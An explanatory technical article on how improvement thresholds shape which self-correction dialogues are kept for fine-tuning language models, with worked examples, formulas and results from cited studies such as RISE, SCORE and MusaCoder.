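# Filtering self-correction dialogues by score improvement: how the threshold shapes what a language model learns

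## What is a self-correction dialogue, and what does it mean to filter by score improvement?

A self-correction dialogue is a generated conversation in which a language model answers a problem, is asked to revise, and answers again, once or several times. Developers have a model generate these dialogues in bulk, score the answers, discard the dialogues that fail some test, and train the model on the rest, hoping it will get better at correcting its own mistakes. A common test is to keep a dialogue only if the revision outscores the first answer by at least a fixed amount, called the improvement threshold. Raising the threshold removes dialogues with smaller improvements, which leaves less training data and limits it to larger corrections. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews generate-then-filter methods in general and concludes that the filtering criterion directly shapes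 what the model learns.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) gives a short example. A number n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and the model has to find the remainder of (n+2)(n+4)(n+6). The model first reduced the product correctly to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but gave the remainder as 1. It then received a stock message that there "might be an error in the solution above", with a request for a corrected solution but no indication of where the error was or whether there was one. In its revision, the model replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, got 24, and reached the right answer, 3.

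### Revising with and without outside feedback

A model that revises with outside feedback receives new information between its two answers. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists code interpreters, proof checkers, retrieved documents and separately trained critic models among the sources. Without outside feedback, the model has only the problem, its first answer and the request to try again. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, and it is much harder. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found that revision works where reliable outside feedback exists. For general tasks, it found no reliable demonstration that a model can correct itself through prompting alone, though large-scale fine-tuning does make this possible.

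Without special training, a model can do worse when asked to revise its answers, which is a reason to train for self-correction. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and then asked it to revise its answers. Before any special training, it got 52.6% right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second, a drop of about 11 points. It corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all problems (the wrong-to-right rate) and changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8% (the right-to-wrong rate). Xia and colleagues report that additional revisions can also lower an untrained model's performance, whereas after fine-tuning for correction, performance rises with the number of rounds and then levels off. These results come mostly from models of 2023 and 2024. Newer reasoning models often check and backtrack inside one long answer,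 a related skill that does not involve a separate request to revise.

A developer can use the true answers to select dialogues and still train for intrinsic self-correction, because the score in an improvement filter does not count as outside feedback in this sense. Kumar and colleagues compare answers with a reference solution only during training. The model never sees the result while revising, and no checker is available once people use the model.

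### How one model gives many answers

Filtering needs variety to work on, and the variety comes from chance. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number zᵢ for every possible next token and turns those numbers into probabilities. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, give the usual formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/γ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/γ)

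The setting γ is the temperature. If the model is choosing between just two tokens, with values 2 and 1, it picks the likelier one about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. One different token early on can change the rest of the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, and 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, as common settings for this kind of data collection.

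In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) sampled repeated solutions from a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The model almost never failed on about 40% of the problems, almost always failed on about 18%, and had mixed results on the rest. These were independent attempts, not revisions, but dialogues with a rising score would probably come mainly from the mixed group, because an answer that is already right cannot improve and a problem beyond the model's ability is seldom solved on a second try.

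### What the score measures

A score is the number a procedure assigns to an answer. For a problem with a known solution, an answer checker can compare the final answer with a reference and return 1 or 0. *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina, 2025) used a lenient version for factual questions, giving 1 to any response that contained the reference answer. For code, developers run unit tests, small checks that a program returns the expected output. Other tasks allow partial credit. In *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a model wrote sentences using a list of required words, and the score was the percentage of those words present.

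When no reference exists, a second model has to supply the score. A reward model is trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer, typically using pairs of answers in which a person preferred one. In the standard design, which Lambert derives step by step, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer i to answer j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the prediction. A judge model is a language model instructed to grade answers, for example from 1 to 10. Reward models and judges both produce proxy scores, which stand in for the quality people want but can differ from it. Test results can differ from it too, because code can pass every unit test and still fail on another input.

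### What fine-tuning does with the survivors

Supervised fine-tuning is further training that makes a model more likely to produce given example texts. For a prompt x and an example text y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token to which the model assigned a low probability adds a lot to this sum, so training raises that probability. The formula does not include the score, so once two dialogues have passed the filter, plain fine-tuning does not distinguish between a revision that gained one point and one that gained seven.

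Developers also decide which parts of the dialogue enter the sum, and leaving parts out is called loss masking. Lambert describes two conventions for conversations, counting only the model's last turn or counting all of its turns. Counting only the last turn trains the model to write a good revision, with the first answer as context. Counting every turn also trains it to write the flawed first answer.

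### The pipeline

With these parts in place the whole procedure is short. Write s(y) for the score of an answer.

1. For each training problem, sample one or more first answers y₁ from the model.
2. Add the request to revise and sample one or more revisions y₂ of each first answer.
3. Score both answers with the same scorer.
4. Compute the improvement, Δ = s(y₂) − s(y₁).
5. Keep the dialogue if Δ ≥ τ, where τ is the improvement threshold.
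6. Fine-tune on the dialogues that remain.
7. Return to the first step with the new model, for as many rounds as seem useful.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran a very similar procedure on two models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, using 500 training questions. For the smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they settled on five first answers per question and five revisions of each, which makes 12,500 dialogues a round. When they sampled only one first answer and one revision per question, none of that model's revisions in the first round improved on its first answer, so there was nothing to train on.

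When the process is repeated, the first answers in later rounds can come from either the original model or the latest one. Data generated by the current version of the model being trained is called on-policy data. Each round of fine-tuning can also start from either model. Restarting from the original limits drift, while continuing from the latest lets both gains and errors accumulate.

Adjusting the threshold τ gives fine control over which dialogues are kept only if the score can take enough different values. With a checker that returns 1 or 0, Δ can only be −1, 0 or 1, so every τ above 0 and up to 1 selects the same dialogues, those that went from wrong to right. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about minimum scores for single answers, contrasting their 0-or-1 rewards with an earlier method, ReST, which raised its minimum in steps.

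### Six dialogues on a scale of 1 to 10

Suppose a language model has produced six dialogues and a judge model grades the answers from 1 to 10. The last column uses a different rule, an absolute threshold, which sets a minimum score for one answer. Here the revision must score at least 8, regardless of the first answer's score.

| First answer → revision | Δ | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 4 | Revision ≥ 8 |
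|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 8 | 5 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| 5 → 6 | 1 | keep | drop | drop | drop |
| 9 → 9 | 0 | drop | drop | drop | keep |
| 2 → 4 | 2 | keep | keep | drop | drop |
| 8 → 5 | −3 | drop | drop | drop | drop |
| 7 → 9 | 2 | keep | keep | drop | keep |

The acceptance rate, the share of dialogues that pass, falls from four in six at τ = 1 to three in six at τ = 2 and one in six at τ = 4. The absolute threshold also keeps three dialogues, but not the same three as τ = 2. At τ = 2 the filter keeps 2 → 4, a poor answer revised into a slightly less poor one, and the model will train on the revised answer as an example of what to write. The filter drops 9 → 9, whose final score is as high as any in the set. No revision could have made it pass, because an answer that starts at 9 can gain only one point.

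Score improvement therefore doesn't measure the quality of the training text. Without any filter, the six revisions average 6.8. The four that pass τ = 1 average 6.75, because the filter removes a 9 along with a 5 and keeps a 4. The average is 7.0 at τ = 2, 8.0 at τ = 4 (from one dialogue), and 8.7 under the absolute threshold. A developer who wants good final answers would do better with the absolute rule. But that rule doesn't distinguish corrected answers from those that were already good, and a model trained mostly on the latter gets few examples of mistakes being corrected.

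Absolute rules are common. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) describes a self-correction dataset that includes any dialogue with a correct final answer. *ChatGLM-Math* (2024) filters single answers by requiring a minimum score from a judge, generally 0.7.

Reward models are trained by comparing answers to the same prompt. This doesn't set a common zero point across prompts, so a score of 8 on one problem may not mean the same on another. But the difference in score between two answers to the same problem can be read as a probability of preference. If the reward model is accurate, Δ = 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person would prefer the revision, Δ = 2 to 88%, and Δ = 4 to 98%. These probabilities don't apply to a judge's scores from 1 to 10, where a point has no fixed meaning.

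### Why the name "rejection sampling" misleads

Papers often call generate-and-filter training rejection sampling. The term comes from statistics, where it refers to a procedure for drawing samples from a target distribution q chosen in advance. The procedure uses a second distribution p that is easier to sample from, and a constant M large enough that q(x) ≤ M·p(x) everywhere. One draws x from p and accepts it with probability q(x)/(M·p(x)), so the accepted draws follow q exactly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this definition and notes that many language-model papers instead use the name for picking the best of n answers.

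*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted the statistical procedure to language models. It samples from the model's own distribution, reweighted toward high-reward answers. A candidate with reward r is accepted with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted and a larger β means less trust in the reward. If the six dialogues are candidates for a single prompt, with Δ as the reward and β = 2, then on the first pass 3 → 8 is certain to be accepted, 7 → 9 and 2 → 4 each have a 22% chance, 5 → 6 has 14%, 9 → 9 has 8%, and even 8 → 5 has about 2%.

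An improvement threshold doesn't accept dialogues at random. It keeps every dialogue with Δ ≥ τ, so the survivors follow the model's own distribution restricted to those dialogues. In that narrow sense it is a special case of statistical rejection sampling, but the developer chooses τ rather than a target distribution and accepts whatever distribution results. For language models, rejection sampling means generating many candidates and training only on those that pass a test. Best-of-N sampling, as Lambert notes, also generates and scores candidates, but it returns the top answer to the user without training the model.

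### From single answers to pairs

Filtering by score improvement grew out of work that filtered single answers. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on many questions, kept the reasoning that led to the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, their model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) collected correct solutions that worked through the same problem in different ways. Singh and colleagues applied the repeated process to larger models and harder mathematics and programming problems, where the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. Meanwhile, Welleck and colleagues had selected pairs of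 answers instead of single ones. They pooled many outputs for each prompt, matched outputs with higher-scoring ones, and trained a separate corrector model to turn the worse into the better. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 8.6% to 21.3%. The two outputs in a pair did not have to come from the same conversation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined the two approaches: one model can write both the first answer and its revision, and the rise in score between them determines what the model trains on next.

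## What rules have been used to decide which corrections count as improvements?

The simplest rule counts any rise in score as an improvement. Welleck and colleagues used it in 2022 to choose training pairs for their corrector, and added a preference for revisions that raise the score a lot while changing little of the original. Some later methods require a minimum gain. Others, which score answers only as right or wrong, pick the best of several revisions or test the critique that led to a revision.

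### Pairs from a pool of scored answers

Welleck and colleagues store each sampled answer y in a pool with its score v(y), and pair two answers to the same problem if the second outscores the first:

v(y′) > v(y)

This accepts every Δ above zero. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call the same condition an improving filter, and their alternative, a non-decreasing filter, also keeps right answers that stay right. Welleck and colleagues then draw pairs at random for training, with a probability proportional to

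exp(α·(v(y′) − v(y)) + β·s(y, y′)) / Z(y)

Here s measures how similar the two texts are, so the second term favours revisions close to the original. The settings α and β determine how much improvement and closeness count. Z(y) is the sum of the weights of all available revisions of y, and dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the task is to write a sentence containing five given words, and the score is the share of those words present. The first answer contains one of them. One revision contains two, a gain of 0.2, and another contains four, a gain of 0.6. With α = 5 and equal closeness to the first answer, their weights are e¹ ≈ 2.7 and e³ ≈ 20.1, so training draws the larger correction about 7.4 times as often. If β is also 5, training draws both equally often when the smaller correction's closeness is 0.4 higher.

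A threshold of τ = 0.4 would remove the smaller correction, while the weighting only makes it rarer. The two approaches differ more when a first answer has no large correction. Because Z(y) is separate for each first answer, an answer whose only correction gains 0.2 gets the same total probability as one with a correction that gains 0.8. The threshold would drop the answer with only the 0.2 correction from training.

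After some training, the corrector revises answers in the pool. The revisions join the pool with their scores, and the cycle repeats. On GSM8K, the corrector reached 23.96% with this step and 17.60% without it.

### What the ablation measured

Welleck and colleagues tested which parts of the selection rule mattered by removing one part at a time and retraining. They did this on two tasks. In one, the model solves a mixed set of arithmetic problems by writing short programs, and in the other, it writes a sentence from required words.

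| | Arithmetic: % correct | Sentences: % of required words present |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.24 | 94.55 |
| Without weighted sampling | 77.25 | 93.49 |
| Without the pairing rule | 62.35 | 91.76 |
| No corrector | 49.02 | 91.38 |

The direction of the change mattered far more than the weighting. Removing the weights lowered performance by about one point on each task. Removing the pairing rule lowered it by 15.9 points on arithmetic and by 2.8 points on sentences, where the loss was almost all of the corrector's benefit.

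The ablation doesn't show whether the size of the gain matters. In the arithmetic task, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so every pair that passes the pairing rule gains exactly 1. The factor exp(α) therefore appears in the weight of every revision of y and cancels when the formula divides by Z(y). Only closeness can affect which arithmetic pairs are drawn for training, so the one-point loss there reflects the effect of removing closeness alone. In the sentence task the gains vary, but the ablation removed both terms at once, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

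The arithmetic figures also come from a favourable setting in which the corrector rewrote only answers known to be wrong. When it rewrote every answer, the full method scored 73.53%. The ablation therefore doesn't measure damage to right answers, which would probably be the main harm from training on pairs that go from right to wrong.

### Real dialogues and assembled pairs

Welleck and colleagues build their pairs from a pool of a model's answers instead of taking them from real dialogues, which gives them more pairs. If a model gives ten answers to a problem, four right and six wrong, they can form 24 wrong-to-right pairs without the model revising any answer. A real dialogue provides such a pair only when the model corrects its own mistake.

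The disadvantage is a weaker connection between the two answers. If a model samples its answers independently and a checker marks them right or wrong, any wrong answer to a problem can be paired with any right one. A model can fit these pairs just as well by ignoring the first answer and solving the problem again. The closeness term restores some of the connection, because it favours right answers that resemble the wrong one. In a real dialogue, the model sees its first answer when it writes the revision, so the two are already connected. But neither kind of data is sufficient by itself. Kumar and colleagues trained models on each kind and got little or no self-correction from either.

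### Minimum gains and graded scores

A threshold τ on the score gain Δ can produce as many different improvement filters as Δ has possible positive values, because moving τ between two neighbouring values doesn't change which corrections pass. A right-or-wrong score allows one filter, a count of how many of five required words appear allows five, and a judge's whole-number mark from 1 to 10 allows nine.

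Partial credit can turn a right-or-wrong task into a graded one. In *AREX-2*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent (a model that works over many steps using software tools) to keep improving its solutions to programming problems. Where possible, they scored a program by the fraction of hidden tests it passed. They reasoned that a graded score makes each round informative, while a pass-or-fail result shows only that the agent hasn't succeeded yet.

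Repeated sampling is another way to get a graded score. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, a critic model comments on a wrong answer and the original model writes several revisions. The critique enters the critic's training data only if more than half of these revisions are correct. The first answer scored 0, so the share of correct revisions equals the average improvement. The rule is in effect an improvement threshold of 0.5, applied to the average over a critique's revisions instead of to a single revision.

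*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes up to five rounds of revision, after which the final version is kept if its graded score is higher than the original's by any amount. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) uses a judge model to compare answers directly at each round instead of calculating a difference in scores, and stops when revision no longer helps. Without the judge, the answers grew wordier, and the ninth answer beat the sixth only 40% of the time.

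The clearest numerical minimum for real dialogues comes from work on program speed. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, trained models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. In each dialogue, the model writes a kernel, receives outside feedback from a test system that reports errors or running times, and tries again. Dialogues last up to five turns, with up to three more for hard tasks.

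Cheng and colleagues keep a dialogue only if its last program is correct. If the dialogue contains several correct programs, the last must also run at least 1.2 times as fast as the first correct one. For example, if the first correct kernel takes 12 milliseconds, the last must take 10 or less. If the score is the negative logarithm of the running time, this speed requirement is an ordinary improvement threshold with τ = ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18. It was meant to keep the training set from filling with long dialogues that never made the program faster.

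The choice of which two versions to compare also affects which dialogues pass. A dialogue whose correct kernels take 12, 8 and then 10 milliseconds passes, although its last revision made the program slower. A dialogue that reaches its first correct kernel on the last turn also passes, whatever the kernel's speed, because there is no earlier correct version to compare it with.

Earlier research on programs written by people used similar minimums, though it did not test self-correction. *Learning to Improve Code Efficiency* (2022) paired similar solutions from a programming competition when one was at least 1.2 times as fast as the other. Like Welleck and colleagues' weights, this rule combines similarity with improvement, but it uses a fixed minimum gain. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023) paired versions of a program from one programmer's series of edits when running time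 fell by more than 10%, a speedup of more than about 1.11 times. This left 77,967 training pairs from 1,474 problems.

Measurement error is a good reason for a minimum of this kind. With noisy scores, a rule that accepts any gain will accept some pairs in which nothing improved. Timing tests for the 2023 dataset, on 500 pairs in which the "slow" and "fast" programs were identical, showed that reliable timing was a serious difficulty, so speed was measured in a simulator that gives the same result on every run. RS-DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also requires a minimum gap between the two answers' rewards.

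Two absolute thresholds can also guarantee a minimum gain. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 method called Agent-R, which classes an agent's attempts at a task as bad if their final reward is below one threshold and good if it is above another. The agent finds the first faulty action in a bad attempt, and Agent-R builds a correction by joining the steps before that action to the later part of a good attempt. If bad means below 0.3 and good means above 0.7, every pair gains more than 0.4. But a rise from 0.35 to 0.95 doesn't qualify, even though it exceeds that minimum gain, because the first attempt scored above 0.3.

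Qian and colleagues apply an absolute threshold at the end of the process, keeping an entire run if its best submission reaches a level set relative to a reference solution. They also admit only tasks on which a simple baseline program scores well below that reference, so there is room to improve. Because the selection rule doesn't compare the agent's first and last submissions, an agent that starts near the required level can pass with little improvement. The rule sets no conditions for individual rounds, because removing the failures would leave the model without examples of recovery. Failed attempts remain as context, but loss masking excludes steps that made no progress from the loss.

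### Choosing the best of several revisions

When scores are only right or wrong, a developer can't tighten the filter by raising τ, but can change how many revisions the model attempts. *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called RISE. The model answers a problem, then receives a fixed instruction to look for its mistake and correct it. In the version that uses only the model's own output, the model writes 16 candidate revisions, and the highest-scoring one becomes the next turn in the dialogue. In the other version, a stronger model supplies the improved answer.

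Best-of-16 selection keeps the best of 16 revisions without comparing them with the first answer. If each revision independently has a 10% chance of being right, at least one will be right about 81% of the time. At a 2% chance, this falls to 28%. Qu and colleagues want no dialogue in the data to get worse from one turn to the next. Picking the best of 16 makes that unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since all 16 revisions of a right answer could be wrong.

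The model being trained writes the first answers. In the version without a stronger model, it also writes the revisions, so the whole dialogue is its own output, though it had many tries at the revision. When a stronger model writes the revision, the dialogue shows a correction that the model being trained may have been unable to make.

RISE also differs from an ordinary filter in what happens next. Unsuccessful answers can stay in the training data with a smaller weight. The basic weight is exp(r/T), where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and T controls how sharply the weights differ. Qu and colleagues found that this favoured easy problems, on which most answers are already right, so they measured each reward relative to the average for its problem:

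weight = exp((r − r̄)/T)

When T = 1, a right answer has weight e^0.1 ≈ 1.1 on a problem where 90% of attempts succeed and e^0.9 ≈ 2.5 on one where 10% succeed, so it counts more than twice as much on the harder problem.

Qu and colleagues found that training on all the data worked better than training only on successes. Keeping only successes also left fewer examples. They also found that the model learned more about improving from a good answer that followed failed attempts than from one that came directly after the question.

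The results depended on where the revisions came from. After one round of training on its own revisions, Llama-3-8B solved 65.6% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt and 73.8% by majority vote over five successive turns. A vote over five independent first answers did better, at 80.7%. For the older Llama 2, after two rounds of training with a stronger model's help, five successive turns did better than five independent answers, at 55.0% against 51.0%.

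### Filtering the critique as well as the answer

A revision can be right even when the explanation before it is confused. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) wanted models to explain an error before correcting it, so their method, SCORE, filters the explanations as well as the corrections.

In SCORE, the model writes ten solutions to each problem, and a checker labels them right or wrong. SCORE then pairs every wrong solution with every right one for the same problem and asks the model for a step-by-step critique of the wrong solution, with the right one as a hint. The critique must have one comment for each step, copy each step exactly, and give the correct final answer in its last comment.

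In the last test, the model tries to revise the wrong solution using the critique, and SCORE discards the critique if the revision is wrong. Every surviving example therefore goes from a wrong answer to a right one, an improvement of 1, but the critique must also have passed the earlier tests.

On GSM8K, Llama-2-13B-chat wrote 56,843 critiques. The three rules left 36,337, and the revision test left 14,499, or 25.5% of the original. About 60% of the critiques that reached the revision test failed it, even though each already contained the correct final answer. For a smaller model, Gemma-7B-it, only 8.8% of the GSM8K critiques passed every filter. On CommonsenseQA, 57.4% of Llama's critiques and 31.9% of Gemma's passed.

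In the resulting examples, the model wrote the wrong solution itself and revised it in response to the critique. But it wrote the critique while looking at a correct solution, which it won't have when people use it. Before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues remove this hint and cut the critique down to its comment on the first wrong step, because finding every error at once is too difficult without the hint. The model thus learns to produce a correction after a shorter critique than the one that prompted it.

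Zhang and colleagues report that the trained models outperformed the originals by an average of 14.6% when GPT-4 decided which answers needed revision. The models struggled when a verifier trained from the small model itself made that decision. Training on the filtered critiques had taught them something about correcting errors, but not how to detect them.

### Building a dialogue in stages

*Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included the decision whether to revise in the training data. In its dialogues, the model solves a problem, judges whether its answer is right, and revises only if it judges the answer wrong. Untrained models seldom do all of this successfully in one attempt, so Xiong and colleagues sample each stage separately and join the results, a method they call sequential rejection sampling.

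1. Sample 50 first answers to each problem.
2. Sample eight self-evaluations of each answer and keep one that agrees with the answer checker.
3. Tell the model that its answer is wrong, whether or not it is. Sample eight revisions of each wrong answer and four of each right one.
4. Join the stages and keep dialogues of the permitted types, with at most one for each first answer.

Suppose a model recognises a wrong answer 20% of the time and repairs it 10% of the time. A complete dialogue then succeeds 2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of eight dialogues succeeds is about 15%. If the model instead makes eight separate tries at each stage, the chance of at least one success at both stages is about 47%, for the same number of evaluations and revisions.

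The method keeps three types of dialogue. In the first, the model gives a wrong answer, recognises the error and corrects it. In the second, it gives a right answer that is labelled wrong, and its revision is still right. In the third, it gives a right answer, judges it right and stops. The filter discards revisions that end in a wrong answer. In the second type, loss masking limits training to the revision, so that the model doesn't learn the false verdict. The researchers prompt the model for each part separately and then assemble its responses into a complete dialogue.

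With the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the procedure produced 32,000 training dialogues, divided roughly evenly between right and wrong first answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the trained model's accuracy rose from 72.6% on its first attempt to 77.2% at the end. Xiong and colleagues also trained the same base model on an equal number of examples containing only successful revisions of wrong answers, and its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 70.4%. Both models changed wrong answers to right ones on 5.0% of problems. The model trained with self-evaluations did better because it changed right answers to wrong ones on only 0.4% of problems, compared with 6.2% for the model trained without them.

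In a separate experiment with a Llama 3 model, Xiong and colleagues took a training set with equal numbers of right and wrong first answers and added 60,000 dialogues in which the model wrongly judges a right answer to be an error but still ends with a right answer. An improvement threshold above zero would have discarded all 60,000. With them included, the chance that the model would replace a right answer with a wrong one after misjudging it fell from 45.0% to 36.1%. Final accuracy on MATH rose only from 40.1% to 40.3%, partly because the model also corrected slightly fewer wrong answers.

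## Which dialogues does an improvement threshold let through?

An improvement threshold keeps dialogues in which the revision scores sufficiently higher than the first answer, but that gap can be large without a good correction. The first answer may have been unusually bad, or the model may have solved the problem from scratch on its second attempt. The scorer may also have marked the first answer too low or the revision too high. A strict threshold favours all of these cases along with real corrections, and the size of each effect can be calculated with fairly simple arithmetic.

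### Low first scores

On a scale of 1 to 10, a first answer with score s₁ can gain at most 10 − s₁ points, so its dialogue can pass a threshold of τ only if s₁ ≤ 10 − τ. At τ = 4, no dialogue whose first answer scores above 6 can pass. A first answer that scores 6 needs a perfect revision, while one that scores 2 needs a revision that scores at least 6. Because of this ceiling effect, a strict threshold keeps only dialogues that begin with a poor answer.

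Low first scores would have an advantage even on a scale with no maximum, because Δ subtracts the first score. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* calls this mathematical coupling. *Most evidence for the compensation account of cognitive training is unreliable* (Smoleń, Jastrzebski and colleagues, 2018) examines it in studies of memory and attention training, which often reported that the people with the lowest scores before training gained the most. It shows that the first score and the gain correlate at −0.71 even when the scores before and after training are unrelated, provided both have the same variance. If each score has variance σ², the covariance of s₁ with s₂ − s₁ is −σ² and the standard deviation of the gain is √2·σ, so the correlation is −1/√2.

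The table below works out an extreme case, in which both scores are independent random whole numbers from 1 to 10.

| τ | Highest first score that can pass | Dialogues kept | Average first score | Average revision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 10 | 100% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 45% | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 36% | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 21% | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 10% | 2.0 | 9.0 |

At τ = 4, the dialogues that pass look like impressive corrections, with average scores rising from 2.7 to 8.3, although chance produced all of them. Real revisions are usually similar in quality to the first answers, which weakens the correlation between the first score and the gain. If the two scores have equal variance and correlate at r, that correlation is −√((1 − r)/2), which is −0.5 at r = 0.5 and −0.32 at r = 0.8.

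The ceiling matters most for models that already answer well. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI judge models repeatedly scored answers to 29 varied tasks. Yagubyan chose high-quality answers from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. If most of a model's first answers score 9 or 10, a threshold of 2 can keep only the few dialogues that start with a lower score.

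Education researchers have a similar problem when they compare students who start at different levels. One response is the normalised gain, which divides the gain by the largest gain available:

g = (s₂ − s₁) / (10 − s₁)

By this measure, 8 → 9 and 2 → 6 are equal, since each covers half of the remaining distance. But a one-point error in the revision's score changes g by 0.125 when the first answer scored 2, and by 1 when it scored 9. *Normal gains*, a study of such measures, argues that measurement error can make normalised gains depend on the starting score again. A filter based on g would admit more dialogues with good first answers, but scoring errors would also affect those dialogues more.

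### Problems of medium difficulty

With a right-or-wrong score, only wrong-to-right dialogues can pass. Suppose the model ignores its first answer when it revises, and each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. A failure followed by a success then has probability p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.1, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. Problems of medium difficulty therefore supply the most wrong-to-right dialogues.

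Right-to-wrong dialogues occur at the same rate as wrong-to-right ones, p(1 − p), so the model's accuracy is p on both attempts and revising doesn't improve it. The filter hides this because it discards the right-to-wrong dialogues and keeps the wrong-to-right ones. At p = 0.5, a quarter of all dialogues would pass as corrections, even though the model never looked for an error.

The mathematics model that Deng and colleagues sampled had mixed results on 42% of the problems, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. If its success rates on this mixed group were spread evenly between 0 and 1, p(1 − p) would average one sixth for the group, and about 7% of all dialogues would go from wrong to right. Problems with success rates between 25% and 75%, about a fifth of the whole set, would supply 69% of the mixed group's wrong-to-right dialogues.

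Sampling several revisions shifts the balance towards harder problems if the developer keeps one successful revision for each first answer. With k independent revisions, the chance of getting a usable dialogue is

(1 − p)·(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each attempt is independently correct with probability p, the chance of a wrong first answer followed by at least one correct revision is highest at p = 0.5 for one revision, at about 0.30 for five, and at about 0.16 for the 16 revisions that Qu and colleagues sampled in RISE. The extra attempts make success likely on harder problems, where wrong first answers are also more common.

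For a right-or-wrong score, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the score, so the filter passes the most dialogues on problems where the model is least consistent. The same is true of graded scores. Suppose the scores of independent answers follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation 2 on one problem and 1 on another. At τ = 4, about 7.9% of dialogues on the first problem pass, against 0.23% on the second. The first problem therefore supplies about 34 times as many training examples, whatever the problems' average scores.

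### Corrections and lucky retries

Real revisions usually depend on the first answer. If the model repairs a wrong first answer to a given problem with probability a, wrong-to-right dialogues occur at a rate of (1 − p)·a. Seeing the first answer helped if a is larger than p, but if a is smaller, the model would have done better to start again.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared two ways of retrying after a failed program, using 378 short programming tasks. The model either received the original task again (blind resampling) or also saw its failed program, with or without the test results. Each model had up to eight retries. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the tasks by blind resampling and 68.8% when it saw its failed program, whether or not it also saw the test results. With 7 billion parameters, the results were statistically tied, at 82.0% for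 blind resampling and 81.0% with the failed program and test results.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. If a model copies its first answer with probability c and otherwise starts afresh, it corrects a wrong answer with probability a = (1 − c)·p, and wrong-to-right dialogues occur at rate (1 − c)·p(1 − p). Copying therefore reduces the number of dialogues that pass, but the retries in those dialogues are still fresh attempts, and medium problems still dominate.

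The evidence is mixed. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), models wrote eight solutions to each problem, criticised and revised each one over four rounds, and took a majority vote. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on MATH500 this way, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrevised solutions. Revision used much more computation, so the comparison doesn't show that it works better than using the same amount on new attempts. Without the explicit critique, the model still scored 55.6%, so most of the gain didn't depend on it writing down what was wrong.

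Another check is the right-to-wrong rate, which equals the wrong-to-right rate if attempts are independent, even across a mixture of easy and hard problems. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues measured both rates without outside feedback in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). One of their tasks, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, is hard to solve but easy to check. Mistral Large corrected wrong answers on 32.5% of these problems and spoiled right ones on 2.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 17.9% and spoiled none. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% and spoiled 13.25%.

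Independent retries can't explain the results on logical formulas, where the models must have been more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. The multiple-choice result is roughly what we would expect if the model changed answers without knowing which were wrong. An improvement filter would keep the repaired answers in both cases, and we couldn't tell them apart by their scores.

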